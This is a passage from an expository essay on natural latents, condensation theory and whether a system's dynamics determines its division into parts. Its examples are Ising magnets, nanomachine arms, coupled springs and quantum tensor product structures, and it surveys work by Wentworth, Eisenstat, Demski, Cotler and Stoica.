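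| Width of the cell | Molecules in the cell | Error in the temperature | Error in the density | Temperature difference across the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nanometres | 24 | 50 kelvin | 20% | 0.00000001 kelvin |
| 1 micrometre | 24 million | 0.05 kelvin | 0.02% | 0.000001 kelvin |
| 10 centimetres | 2.4 × 10²² | Negligible | Negligible | 0.1 kelvin |

The smallest cell is useless as a thermometer. The other two differ in width by a factor of 100,000, yet observers who use them at the same height will agree on the temperature to within about a tenth of a kelvin. Someone who needs only that precision can choose any width in that range. Neither cell is suitable for measuring to a thousandth of a kelvin, because the smaller is too noisy and the larger averages over air at different temperatures. A width of 0.1 millimetres would work, since the noise and the temperature difference across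 the cell are then both at most about a ten-thousandth of a kelvin.

The range has an upper limit because real gases are only approximately at equilibrium. Two cells three metres apart in height differ by 3 kelvin, so even an exact measurement of one cell's temperature no longer gives the other's. The latent over those cells would have to be something like the temperature at a reference height, and an observer would need to know the temperature gradient to recover it from one cell.

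### Which changes of boundary are provably safe

Some of this stability can be proved. As shown earlier, a strong natural latent remains one when a modeller merges parts, so long as at least two remain. It also remains one when the modeller leaves some parts out, since the remaining parts are still independent given the latent and each still determines it. Strong natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so anyone who looks for one over the merged or reduced list will find the same summary.

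Moving an edge is different, because the new part gains some variables and loses others. One can still prove that the latent survives if the edge stays within certain limits. Suppose the grid contains two small cores, K₁ and K₂, that each determine the latent Λ. Suppose that each core lies inside a larger zone, Z₁ or Z₂, and that the two zones are independent given Λ. Now choose any part P₁ that contains K₁ and lies inside Z₁, and any P₂ that contains K₂ and lies inside Z₂. Then

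H(Λ|P₁) ≤ H(Λ|K₁), and likewise for P₂, and

I(P₁;P₂|Λ) ≤ I(Z₁;Z₂|Λ).

By the entropy inequality, strong redundancy still holds when parts merge. The mutual information inequality holds because leaving out variables never increases the information that two sets share. If the cores and zones satisfy the conditions exactly, Λ is a strong natural latent over every such pair of parts. If they satisfy them only approximately, neither error gets larger wherever the edges are placed between core and zone.

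In the grid of a million spins, the zones can be the halves on either side of the 40-column strip, with 480,000 spins each, and each core can be nine distant spins. Each of the other 959,982 spins in the zones can be included in its zone's part or left out, which gives 2^959,982 pairs of parts. The overall direction is a natural latent for every pair, with a redundancy error of at most about 0.0001 bits.

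Even so, these pairs are a tiny minority of the possible pairs. If a modeller can put each of the million spins into one part, the other or neither, there are 3^1,000,000 choices, or about 2^1,584,963. Almost all of them scatter both parts across the whole grid. In a random choice, two neighbouring spins fall into different parts with probability 2/9, and by the same counting as for the chessboard, the parts then share at least 50 bits beyond the direction. The summary therefore survives many choices of parts for the magnet, but it survives most choices only among parts that are compact, large and well separated. With dogs, by contrast, random groups work well because few of the animals are related.

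The result also applies to only one kind of division at a time, so it does not cover observers who disagree about whether the parts are regions or moments. No core made of pieces at one moment determines the shape of the whole chair, and no core made of moments determines where the chair was at some other moment. The proof also requires the zones to lie within a single object. In the row of patches from two gears, a zone that extended across both gears could contain some parts that reveal only one gear's direction and others that reveal both.

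Whether a system has suitable cores and zones is an empirical question. For the Ising model, the answer follows from an exact solution, and for gases it rests on well-tested physics. Wentworth and Lorell rely on a simplified mental model of a rigid body for chairs, and for dogs on the plausible assumption that unrelated animals are independent given the general properties of the species.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that divides a system into parts in many different ways and measures how much the natural latent changes. Wentworth and Lorell tested their resampling procedure numerically on a system of normally distributed variables. The latent they knew in advance and the one the procedure constructed had almost the same strong redundancy error, about 2.1 bits each. But both latents used the same list of variables, so the test did not vary the division.

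Wentworth and Lorell's other evidence is indirect. They point to the speed at which children learn words and to research suggesting that different neural networks largely converge on common internal representations. This evidence fits the idea that summaries are stable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the parts. Children have similar eyes and ears, and networks trained on similar images often receive them as grids of pixels. Their agreement could come from a shared division as easily as from a summary that survives many divisions.

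One could test this view directly by simulating an Ising grid, having several observers place their chunks independently, and comparing the summaries they compute. At a temperature of 2.0, the exact solution already predicts the result closely, so the test would be more informative for a system such as a flame or a living cell, where no exact solution gives the correlation length.

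## The view that parts and summaries must be found together

In the magnet, any nine distant spins reveal the overall direction, but a small piece of an animal usually reveals the species only if it contains DNA. A much bigger sample from inside the stomach may not reveal it, and no single atom does, since an atom in any given state could equally belong to a dog, a cat or an elephant. A robot has no DNA, so its parts differ even more in how much they reveal. A small piece of its memory hardware may identify the model when a whole arm does not.

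The best shape of a part varies, as does its best size. A reader can often guess a book's topic from a short passage, since a single word such as "photosynthesis" is nearly enough to identify it. Letters picked at random from throughout the book show only how common each letter is. If the letter e makes up 12.0% of one book and 12.5% of another, a reader who only counts e's needs about 17,000 scattered letters before the difference is twice the sampling error.

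Scattered samples sometimes work better. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's work imagined a nanomachine in which the position of any one arm is compatible with several activities. Suppose the machine has three rigid arms of 1,000 atoms each and four equally likely states.

| State | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Up | Up | Up |
| Digging | Up | Down | Down |
| Travelling | Down | Up | Down |
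| Repairing | Down | Down | Up |

Each atom shows whether its arm is up, and otherwise jiggles independently. Examining all 1,000 atoms of one arm gives 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the state, while examining just two atoms from different arms gives both. Three atoms picked at random come from at least two arms 89% of the time.

The arms are related in the same way as the two coins and the variable that compares them, so the state is not a strong natural latent when each arm is treated as a part. It becomes one if the modeller puts half of every arm into one part and the other halves into another. Physical adjacency alone wouldn't suggest that division, and a modeller would look for it only after suspecting that the state depends on several arms at once. Some researchers conclude that modellers have to look for parts and summaries together.

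Using moments as the parts avoids the problem. In a three-dimensional film of the atoms, every frame contains the whole dog, so the fact that it is a dog is redundant across the frames. The commenter who raised this option thought it unambitious, because it doesn't explain how atoms that reveal nothing separately can reveal a dog together.

### Redundancy over collections of subsets

One proposal replaces the partition with a collection of subsets, which may overlap. Let α be such a collection. A latent Λ is redundant over α if one can recover it from each subset in the collection, so that H(Λ|S) is zero, or at most a small error ε, for every S in α. Strong and weak redundancy are two special cases:

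strong: α = { {X₁}, {X₂}, …, {Xₙ} }

weak: α = { all but X₁, all but X₂, …, all but Xₙ }

For the machine's state, α contains all three million pairs of atoms from different arms. For a dog, α could contain every set of atoms that is enough to recognise the dog.

A collection needs to list only the smallest sufficient subsets, because any larger set that contains one of them also determines the latent. The redundancy lattice, a structure from the study of how several variables share information, orders all such collections. There are 18 for three variables, 166 for four and 7,579 for five.

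Two people who use the same collection will usually find the same latent. Suppose the variables take finitely many values, Λ mediates exactly between all of them, and each subset in α determines another variable, R. If no variable belongs to every subset, then Λ determines R. Given Λ, the variables are independent, so every combination of their individually possible values can occur. For any variable Xᵢ, some subset in α leaves it out and still determines R, so changing Xᵢ alone can't change R. As in the earlier argument about three coin flips, R must then have only one possible value for each value of Λ.

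The result can fail without the condition on α. Suppose one person holds a key, which is a random bit, and two others each hold the same encrypted copy of a random one-bit message. The key and either copy together reveal the message. The encrypted copy alone mediates between the three variables, because the key is independent of it, but it reveals nothing about the message. The proof doesn't apply here because the key belongs to both sufficient subsets.

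With a collection, the modeller no longer has to choose one partition or one size of part, but they still need the list of variables and a way of choosing the collection. Defining the collection as whatever subsets reveal the latent would be too permissive, because the whole system reveals every function of its variables, so every such function would qualify. One suggestion is to prefer collections with many small subsets and to require mediation as well. A latent would then be optimal if it couldn't be improved on one of these criteria without getting worse on another. This rules out poor latents but may leave many optimal ones, some recoverable from a few small subsets and others from many larger ones.

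### Why a fixed percentage fails

Wentworth wanted a condition between the strong and weak versions, because nobody can recognise a dog from one atom, but people can still recognise one with many atoms missing. He hoped for a theorem that if most random samples of 2% of the atoms reveal the latent, then the atoms are nearly independent given the latent, with an error that shrinks as the percentage does. He reported that the obvious version is false, because information can be encoded so that no sample below a certain size reveals it.

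Shamir's secret sharing, a polynomial code, is an example. In one version, a polynomial has 20 random coefficients, each a whole number from 0 to 1,008, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by the prime number 1,009. The polynomial's values at 1 through 1,000 are stored in 1,000 variables. Any 20 of these values determine the polynomial, just as two points determine a straight line, and therefore determine the other 980 values. Any 19 give no information about any other single value.

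A modeller who tests samples of 20 variables, or 2% of the total, finds that the polynomial is a perfect latent. With samples of 19 variables, or 1.9%, only a constant can be recovered from every sample, and that constant leaves 980 × log₂ 1,009, or about 9,780 bits, of total correlation unexplained.

Wentworth thought that such a code would need variables with exponentially large entropy, so the theorem might still hold if their size were reasonably limited. The simplest code does need them, because it splits the hidden information separately for every possible group of 20 variables. Hiding one bit that way would take about 7 × 10³⁹ bits per variable. But the polynomial code needs only 10 bits per variable, so a limit on size would have to be very tight to exclude it. A better defence might be that living tissue is unlikely to contain such a code, but that wouldn't cover machines designed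 to keep secrets.

### Summaries of one level as the parts of the next

The commenter who described the nanomachine suggested finding summaries level by level. An arm's position is a strong natural latent over the arm's atoms, because any one atom is enough to determine it. The three positions then serve as the parts of the next level, and any two of them determine the machine's state. This requires checking 3,000 single atoms and 3 pairs of arms instead of three million pairs of atoms. Similarly, an observer might identify molecules from atoms, tissues from molecules, and a dog from its body parts. The lower level determines what size the parts are and which of them belong together, so nobody has to choose a single percentage for all summaries.

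Another commenter applied levels to trees. Consider a hundred trees of ten species, with one tree of each species in each of ten backyards. Suppose every tree reveals 5 bits of general facts about trees, 3 bits about its species, 2 bits about its backyard's soil, and some private details, all independent of one another. The general facts are a poor latent over the hundred trees because conditioning on them leaves 450 bits of total correlation, 270 from species and 180 from soil.

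Sorting the trees by species solves this. Over the ten trees of one species, the general facts and the facts about that species together form an exact strong natural latent. The ten summaries, one for each species, then become the parts of the next level, where the general facts alone are an exact strong natural latent. With real trees, there could be further levels for genera and families.

Sorting by backyard works equally well. The first level then contains the general facts and the soil, and the second again contains only the general facts. Nobody could work out the species from the backyard summaries, or the soil from the species summaries. A third way of sorting never puts two trees of the same species or backyard in one group, so every group's summary contains only general facts, much as with random groups of dogs. The commenter suggested choosing groups to make the error at each level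 as small as possible, but that can't decide between these three groupings, because they all have an error of zero.

The commenter recognised that levels can conflict and gave the example of countries and ideologies. People who share an ideology live in many countries, and one country contains people with many ideologies, so a description by ideology can't be merged into a description by country.

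Building in levels means the parts don't all have to be one size, and the different groupings agree about trees in general. But it still needs the lowest-level variables and some rule for grouping them. According to the source of the nanomachine example, the scheme doesn't quite work as it stands, though no reason is given. The tree example starts with a hundred trees rather than a mixture of trees, cars and towels, so somebody has already decided what counts as a tree.

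### Whether the definitions are circular

Other critics raise the same objection using the example of dogs. If "dog" refers to a latent over dogs, one apparently has to know which animals are dogs before one can find the latent. Wentworth replies that two definitions can refer to each other without being empty, and compares them to simultaneous equations. The equations x = 2y and y = x/2 are circular in a harmful way, because they are the same equation rearranged, so any value of x satisfies them. The equations x = 2y and y = x/4 + 1 also define each number in terms of the other, but they have only one solution, x = 4 and y = 2.

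Clustering algorithms solve equations of this kind. One equation assigns each item to a group based on the groups' typical properties, and the other calculates those properties from the items assigned. Suppose six animals have shoulder heights of 20, 24, 28, 60, 64 and 68 centimetres, and an algorithm starts by guessing that two groups have typical heights of 20 and 30. It assigns the two shortest animals to the first group and the rest to the second, which gives averages of 22 and 55. The 28-centimetre animal is now closer to the first average, so it moves to that group. The averages become 24 and 64, and no animal changes groups after that.

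Wentworth accepts that such equations can have several solutions but expects there to be fairly few. His slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, treat language as a form of clustering, with trees, pencils and apples as examples.

The critic replied that people still have to choose which properties to compare. They know to compare genomes, fur and barking because they already know what dogs are like, but they could compare countless other properties. Another commenter observed that even two trees of the same species wouldn't look similar if compared atom by atom.

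The groups a method finds can depend on how the properties are measured. Suppose four animals are either 0.5 or 1 metre long and have a coat brightness of either 2 or 12, with one animal for each combination. K-means, a common clustering method, looks for the groups with the smallest total squared distance from their averages. With lengths in metres, the total is 0.25 if the animals are sorted by brightness and 100 if they are sorted by length, so k-means sorts them by brightness. With lengths in centimetres, the total for sorting by brightness rises to 2,500 while the total for sorting by length stays at 100, so k-means sorts them by length. Methods that also estimate how spread out each group is can avoid this dependence on units, but they still need a list of properties.

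Wentworth considers the choice of properties a separate problem from circularity, and expects most reasonable choices to produce the same clusters. The critic agreed that this stability is an important fact about abstractions, but thought it holds among properties people already know to be relevant. Clustering therefore requires the properties as input, but not advance knowledge of the group's members.

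The critic also suggested judging a concept by what it lets someone do. For example, a gear is a useful concept partly because pushing one point turns the whole thing. This test would give a reason to prefer some properties, but the reason would depend on the agent's purposes, whereas Wentworth wants the environment to determine which concepts are available.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, does the most to make the grouping a result of the analysis. The modeller starts with a list of given variables and can attach a latent to any non-empty subset of them, called the latent's scope, so three variables have seven possible scopes. The latents whose scopes include a variable must together be enough to reconstruct it.

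Abram Demski's 2025 review, *Condensation*, compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. A good filing system keeps the total text the clerk has to fetch as small as possible, whatever the visitor asks.

In symbols, the cost of a set of questions B is

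cost(B) = Σ H(Λ_A | latents with larger scopes that contain A),

where the sum runs over every scope A that overlaps B. The cost can never be less than H(B), the joint entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every B.

Kirchner (2026) gives a small example in *Elementary Condensation*. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two equally likely words on that topic. As with the patches of the toy gear, each word contains 2 bits and any two words together contain 3 bits.

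| How the modeller files the information | Bits filed under each scope | Cost of asking about words 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | {1}: 2, {2}: 2, {3}: 2 | 4 bits |
| The topic under all three words | {1,2,3}: 1, {1}: 1, {2}: 1, {3}: 1 | 3 bits |
| The topic under words 2 and 3 only | {2,3}: 1, {1}: 2, {2}: 1, {3}: 1 | 4 bits |

Only the second arrangement is perfect, because in the others the clerk reads the topic twice. The penalty therefore identifies both which variables a summary is about and what it contains.

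Gillen and Chiang (2026) compare condensation with natural latents in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*. A strong natural latent gives a condensation directly, with the latent filed under all the variables and each variable's remaining details filed separately. Conversely, an approximate condensation gives a weak natural latent over any subset of the variables, made up of every latent that contributes to more than one variable in the subset. The condensation gives a strong natural latent if no smaller group within the subset shares information of its own. One condensation can therefore contain natural latents over many groups, such as clusters of data points and clusters of those clusters.

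If two condensations of the same given variables are both perfect, then for any scope, the latents in one condensation whose scopes equal or contain that scope together determine the corresponding latents in the other. The agreement theorem for strong natural latents is a special case of this result.

Perfect condensation is demanding, however. It requires any single variable in a latent's scope to determine the latent, as Gillen and Chiang explain, so it has the same difficulty with dogs and atoms as strong redundancy. Demski also points out that some systems can't be condensed even approximately. The nanomachine's three arm positions are one of the systems with no perfect condensation. For any three given variables, adding the costs of the single questions, subtracting those of the pairs and adding that of all three leaves exactly the entropy of the latent filed under all three. In a perfect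 condensation of the arms, this would be

1 + 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = −1,

and entropy can't be negative. If each given variable instead contains one atom from every arm, the machine's state can be filed under all of them and a perfect condensation exists. The modeller has to choose suitable given variables first.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat relaxes the requirement. In an almost perfect condensation, one can recover a latent from any sufficiently large set of the variables in its scope. In his example, there are many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two dice. No single observation reveals a die's bias, but enough of them together do. If the scopes in two such condensations are different enough from one another, he expects their latents to match one to one. Otherwise, a small set of latents in one determines each latent in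 the other.

A random walk, in which a position moves up or down by one unit at each step, shows why we can't expect two observers' summaries to match exactly. One observer might summarise a walk of 1,024 steps by its position at step 512, then by its positions near the middle of each half, and so on. Another might include the positions at steps 500 and 520. The position at step 512 typically varies by about 23 units, but the second observer can predict it to within about 2 units from those two positions.

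Counting variables also ignores how they are arranged, the same problem that arose with letters and atoms. If a latent describes the shape of a coloured region, a hundred points close together reveal less about it than a hundred spread across the scene. Eisenstat considers replacing the count with a relation that specifies when one set of variables "almost contains" another. For example, a set could almost contain the latent's scope if every point in the scope lies within some distance of a point in the set. His agreement result would hold for a given relation, but he has no account of where the relation comes from and would prefer one that was itself approximately unique.

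Condensation therefore removes the choice of which variables to group together, at least when a good condensation exists, but it still takes the given variables as input. Demski recommends treating these variables as questions of interest rather than raw observations, because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. His follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), describes the theory as assuming that agents agree on these few variables and deriving agreement on other concepts. The agents only need to agree that the variables exist, and can disagree about their values.

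The size of the given variables also affects which latents appear. In a version of the theory that uses strings of symbols instead of probabilities, recording one flip takes a whole bit, however biased the coin is. Knowing the bias doesn't shorten the record, so the bias doesn't appear as a latent. It does appear if each given variable contains many flips, since a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time can be compressed to about 470 bits. Demski considers this need to group flips a flaw, and suggests allowing symbols of different lengths to avoid it.

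In experiments on real text, Kirchner treated each word position as a variable fixed in advance and looked for shared concepts in the internal activity of small language models. In the first eight words of children's stories, one method found a feature that responds to "once upon a time there was a" and is informative about all eight positions. In twelve-token passages from random places on the web, no method improved on storing each token separately by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner attributes this result to his use of positions and suspects that grammatical units such as noun phrases would work better.

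He adds that the theory provides no algorithm for finding a good condensation. The number of scopes doubles with each given variable, so fifty words have about 10¹⁵ scopes. He also hasn't tested the theorem that two good condensations agree.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what different agents have in common without assuming this. Demski notes that the mathematical results so far are stronger than this aim suggests, since they give conditions under which a single set of latents is correct for the given variables, up to relabeling. Those variables could come from a shared language, similar senses, or a rule that selects subsystems by how they change over time.

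## Whether the dynamics determines a single division into parts

Condensation still starts from variables that someone has to choose. One way to avoid this choice would be to use the system's laws of motion to identify the parts, since those laws are the same for every observer. Wentworth's appeal to locality is a version of this idea. Whether it works depends on how many divisions fit the same dynamics and on what we require of a part.

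### Two masses and three springs

Suppose two equal masses m sit in a row between two walls. A spring of stiffness k ties each mass to the wall beside it, and a spring of stiffness 9k ties the masses to each other. Let x₁ and x₂ be their displacements from rest. The energy stored in the springs is

V = ½k x₁² + ½k x₂² + ½(9k)(x₁ − x₂)²,

and the equations of motion are

m x₁″ = −10k x₁ + 9k x₂
m x₂″ = −10k x₂ + 9k x₁.

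In thermal equilibrium at temperature T, the probability of a pair of positions is proportional to e^(−V/k_BT), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The positions then follow a normal distribution in which each has variance 10k_BT/19k and their covariance is 9k_BT/19k. Their correlation is therefore 0.9, and they share 1.20 bits, the same amount as the two particles considered earlier.

Now let u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Adding and subtracting the equations of motion gives

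m u″ = −k u
m v″ = −19k v.

Physicists call u and v the normal modes. In u, the masses swing together and the middle spring never stretches. In v, they swing in opposite directions at √19 (about 4.4) times the frequency. The stored energy is ½k u² + ½(19k) v², so the probability is a product of a factor for u and a factor for v, and the modes share no information.

The dynamics gives a good reason to treat either description as the natural one. Locality favours the positions. A flick of the left mass changes its motion immediately and affects the right mass only through the spring, but it excites both modes. A sensor that touches one mass measures one position but a mixture of two modes. Dynamical independence favours the modes, because u and its velocity are enough to predict u forever, whereas predicting x₁ requires knowing the state of both masses.

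The dynamics does rule out many other descriptions. The left position and the residual x₂ − 0.9x₁ are also independent at any single moment, but the left position has a correlation of 0.38 with the residual half a fast period later, so these two share 0.11 bits. Among all pairs of variables made by adding multiples of the positions, only the modes are independent at every delay.

This result depends on the details of the springs. If we remove the middle spring, both masses oscillate at the same frequency. The positions are then independent forever, but so are u and v, and so is any other pair obtained by rotating the axes. If we instead let the wall springs stiffen as they stretch, the energy gains a term proportional to

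x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = ½u⁴ + 3u²v² + ½v⁴,

and the middle part couples the modes to each other.

Locality can also mean two things. If it means that few parts interact directly, the modes of the original springs are more local than the positions, because they don't interact at all. The positions are more local only if locality refers to space, and then we have to know where the masses are. With stiffening springs, the two meanings agree more closely. In a row of 1,000 masses joined by such springs, each position still interacts only with its neighbours, but the modes interact in more than a hundred million groups of four.

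### When a quantum system has a local division

Quantum physicists have studied the first meaning in detail because they want to recover space from something more basic. Their counterpart of the equations of motion is the Hamiltonian, an operator that determines a system's energy levels and how its state changes over time. Without a division into parts, a Hamiltonian is just a large matrix. Changing the basis changes the matrix entries but not the list of energy levels, called the spectrum. In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) point out that when such a matrix is written in an arbitrary basis, it is hard to tell whether it describes a chain of magnets or particles in three dimensions.

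A tensor product structure supplies the missing division. Formally, it is a unitary map (a reversible map that preserves the overlaps between states)

T: H → H₁ ⊗ H₂ ⊗ … ⊗ Hₙ

from the system's state space H to a product of smaller state spaces, one for each part. Two maps count as the same structure if they differ only by unitary operations within single parts and by the order of the parts. This is the quantum version of relabelling inside a patch. One can also specify the structure by listing the quantities that belong to each part. Quantities from different parts must be measurable without disturbing one another, and together they must generate every quantity of the whole system.

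There are a great many ways to divide a system into qubits. The unitary operations on a system of n qubits have 4ⁿ − 1 parameters, leaving out an overall phase that has no physical effect. Three parameters per qubit only change that qubit's own axes, so choosing a division means fixing the other 4ⁿ − 3n − 1. For ten qubits, that is 1,048,545 parameters.

Cotler and colleagues look for divisions in which the Hamiltonian is local, meaning it is a sum of terms that each involve only a few parts. It is k-local if no term involves more than k parts. They also allow stricter versions, in which a graph specifies which parts may interact.

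Most Hamiltonians have no local division, as counting parameters shows. A Hamiltonian for ten qubits with only single-qubit and pair terms has 436 coefficients. Thirty of these depend on how we choose the axes of each qubit, which leaves 406 that can affect the energy levels. Ten qubits have 1,024 energy levels, so 406 parameters can't reproduce an arbitrary set of them.

The same count suggests why a local division is usually unique when it exists. Finding a second local division of one Hamiltonian is equivalent to keeping the division and finding a second local Hamiltonian with the same spectrum. Another choice of the 406 numbers would have to match all 1,024 levels, which normally happens only for a special reason. With seven qubits, there are more numbers to choose (190) than levels to match (128). We can therefore expect uniqueness only when each interaction involves a small enough share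 of the parts.

Cotler and colleagues prove that if at least one local Hamiltonian of a given type has a unique local division, then almost all local Hamiltonians of that type do. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume among the possible Hamiltonians. Similarly, if a polynomial is nonzero at even one point, the points where it equals zero have no volume. One theorem covers alternative divisions that differ infinitesimally from the original, and a harder one, which uses algebraic geometry, covers the rest.

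The weak point of the theorem is its assumption, which Cotler and colleagues support numerically by finding an example among chains of a few qubits in which every neighbouring pair interacts in the same way. For that restricted class, the theorem and the example together are effectively a proof. They describe the extension to local Hamiltonians of any finite size as speculation. Their results don't rigorously cover infinite-dimensional state spaces, such as that of a particle moving along a line.

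A Hamiltonian can also be k-local without being local in the ordinary sense. Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio (2025), in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory*, give the example of a chain of qubits in which each interacts with its neighbour and with the qubit 1,000 places further along. Every interaction involves only two parts, so the Hamiltonian is 2-local, but few people would call the physics local. Newtonian gravity is also 2-local, although it acts at any distance. They also cite a 2023 result that most Hamiltonians are approximately 2-local in some division. Requiring approximate 2-locality is more realistic than requiring exact 2-locality, but it excludes much less.

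### A chain with two local descriptions

Some systems have more than one local division, and Cotler and colleagues' main example is a quantum version of the Ising model. A row of n qubits has the Hamiltonian

H = J Σ σᵢᶻσᵢ₊₁ᶻ + h Σ σᵢˣ.

Here σᵢᶻ shows whether qubit i points up or down, and σᵢˣ flips it. J is the strength of the coupling between neighbours and h is the strength of a sideways magnetic field. Now define new qubits with

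μᵢˣ = σᵢᶻσᵢ₊₁ᶻ and μᵢᶻ = σ₁ˣσ₂ˣ…σᵢˣ,

except that the last one has μₙˣ = σₙᶻ. The Hamiltonian becomes

H = J Σ μᵢˣ + h Σ μᵢᶻμᵢ₊₁ᶻ,

apart from two small corrections at the ends. The new qubits also interact only with their neighbours, with the roles of J and h reversed. Yet the two sets of qubits are not local to each other, since μᵢᶻ involves the first i of the old ones. Physicists call such a pair of descriptions dual.

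The quantity μᵢˣ shows whether qubit i matches the next one. The same replacement left the direction of rotation in only one of the gear patches, and it has the same effect here. Suppose J is negative, so that neighbouring qubits tend to point the same way, and the field is negligible. If 1,000 qubits all point up or all point down, the direction appears in every old qubit but only in the last of the new ones. Both divisions are local, so locality in this sense can't determine whether the direction is redundant.

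Classical systems also have dualities. In a footnote, Cotler and colleagues mention four particles on a line that interact only on contact. One can equally describe them as two particles in a plane with nonlocal interactions.

The real world could be one of these exceptions, even though they are rare among all possible Hamiltonians. The theorem covers Hamiltonians picked at random from a broad class, whereas the laws of physics have many symmetries. The Ising chain, one of the simplest models that physicists study, is an exception.

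### Carrying the division forward in time

Cristi Stoica's *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021) raises a more general objection, which applies even when there are no dual descriptions. Stoica argues that if a candidate structure can distinguish physically different states, then physically different structures of the same kind always exist, and one can obtain them by applying a suitable unitary transformation to the candidate.

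The two springs have a classical version of this problem. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions that the masses will have a quarter of a fast period from now. These positions and their velocities are invertible functions of the present positions and velocities, and they obey the same equations of motion. If an experimenter holds the masses at two independently chosen displacements and lets go, the present positions share no information at the moment of release. A quarter of a fast period later, the fast mode is passing through zero, so both masses are at 0.94 times the average of their starting displacements. X₁ and X₂ are therefore always equal. The equations of motion don't distinguish the two pairs of positions, even though one pair shares no information and the other shares all of it.

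The same is true of the copying circuit from quantum Darwinism. A single constant Hamiltonian can carry out all four gates at once by coupling the system qubit to each environment qubit. Afterward, the four environment qubits hold the system's value. We can also evolve the division along with the state, so that each new environment qubit is 0 if the old one matches the system and 1 if it differs. The Hamiltonian has the same form in both divisions, but in the new one every environment qubit is still 0, as it was before the copying, so there are no copies to count.

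Stoica (2024), in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, proves the general result, that the Hamiltonian alone does not determine a unique division, by comparing symmetries. If it did, every transformation that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged would also leave the division unchanged. For n qubits, the transformations that preserve the Hamiltonian have at least 2ⁿ parameters, because one can change the phase of each energy state separately, while those that preserve the division have only 3n + 1. For ten qubits, this is at least 1,024 parameters against 31, so most symmetries of the Hamiltonian change the division.

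Evolution over time is a symmetry of the Hamiltonian, so it would preserve any division that the Hamiltonian uniquely determined. Unentangled parts could then never become entangled, and Soulas and colleagues show that this happens only when the parts don't interact at all. The parts of a unique division therefore wouldn't interact, unlike the parts of our world.

Stoica's result doesn't contradict the theorem in *Locality from the Spectrum*, because the two use different criteria for when divisions count as the same. Cotler and colleagues treat two divisions as equivalent if the Hamiltonian looks the same in both, and claim that there is usually only one local division up to this equivalence. Stoica treats two divisions as different whenever an observer could physically tell them apart. For any two distinct divisions, some state is unentangled in one and entangled in the other, so he counts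 them as different.

Other physicists sometimes overlooked the distinction between "unique" and "unique up to an equivalence". Soulas and colleagues quote Sean Carroll, who wrote that a local factorization is unique up to irrelevant transformations, and that the spectrum is therefore enough to pick out the correct spatial structure. The transformations are irrelevant if one considers only the Hamiltonian, but they matter once there is also a state, because the same state has different entanglement in different divisions, and Carroll's proposal uses this entanglement to define distances in space. Stoica has since reported that Daniel Ranard, who cowrote *Locality from the Spectrum*, and Antoine Soulas agreed in emails in July 2025 that the two claims are different.

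Redundant information depends on the state as well as the Hamiltonian, so Stoica's standard is the relevant one for counting it. The copying circuit has a redundancy of 4 in one division and none in another, though Cotler and colleagues would call the two divisions equivalent.

### Adding the state

The Hamiltonian alone isn't enough to determine a division, but Soulas and colleagues prove that the Hamiltonian and the state |ψ⟩ together can. They assume that no two energy levels are equal and that |ψ⟩ has a nonzero component along every energy eigenstate.

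Under these conditions, applying a polynomial R(H) in the Hamiltonian to the state |ψ⟩ can produce any other state, so the polynomial can serve as a label for the state it produces. For example, take a single qubit with energy levels 0 and 1, in the state |ψ⟩ = c₀|0⟩ + c₁|1⟩. Applying the Hamiltonian gives c₁|1⟩, and subtracting this from |ψ⟩ gives c₀|0⟩. Combinations of these two results give every state of the qubit. If c₁ were zero, the method would never reach |1⟩.

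The next step is to specify, for every address, how entangled each part should be with the rest. At most one division can match the whole list. If two divisions matched it, they would agree about which states are unentangled, because those are the states for which every entropy is zero. A unitary transformation that keeps every unentangled state unentangled can only act within parts or reorder them, so the two divisions would be the same.

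Soulas and colleagues present this as a proof of principle. They acknowledge that the list has a less obvious physical meaning than locality, and that one must choose the number and sizes of the parts beforehand. Most lists don't match any division, and finding out which ones do is known to be hard.

Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, accepts that the division is unique but denies that it is a counterexample to his 2021 theorem, which he says allows unique structures as long as they can't describe observable change. He gives three options for anyone who uses the construction in a world that changes.

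Suppose the list requires that the first part of the actual state has an entropy of 0.3 bits. Applying the rule at noon gives a division in which this is true. Applying it again at one o'clock, with the same list and the state at that time, gives a different division in which the entropy is again 0.3 bits. So under this rule entanglement never changes, which contradicts experiments. To avoid this, one can let the list change over time in exactly the way needed to keep the division fixed, or choose one special moment and keep the division obtained then. Stoica argues that both amount to putting in the division by hand.

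He also compares the method to fixing the electron's mass at its measured value and then claiming that the mass has emerged. This objection is hard to answer, because anyone can start with any division, read off its entropies and obtain a list that selects it, so the method doesn't exclude any division. Stoica thinks that a division that really emerged from the Hamiltonian and the state would rule out some alternatives. By this standard he credits Cotler and colleagues with an example of emergence, because most Hamiltonians have no local form, and those that do are local only in some divisions.

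The two sides also disagree about what a physical theory has to distinguish. Soulas and colleagues hold that two sets of structures related by a single unitary transformation make the same predictions and so describe the same physics. Stoica replies that if one specifies only a Hamiltonian and a state, the world at noon and the world at one o'clock are related in this way. He concludes that a Hamiltonian and a state can't describe change unless we also know which operators correspond to which physical quantities.

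His options leave some room for a shorter rule than a list of entropies. For example, one could choose the local division in which the state was unentangled at some early moment. Most combinations of a Hamiltonian and a state have no such division, so adopting this rule would mean making a substantive claim about the past. One would still have to single out a moment, but specifying one time adds much less than specifying a division of ten qubits.

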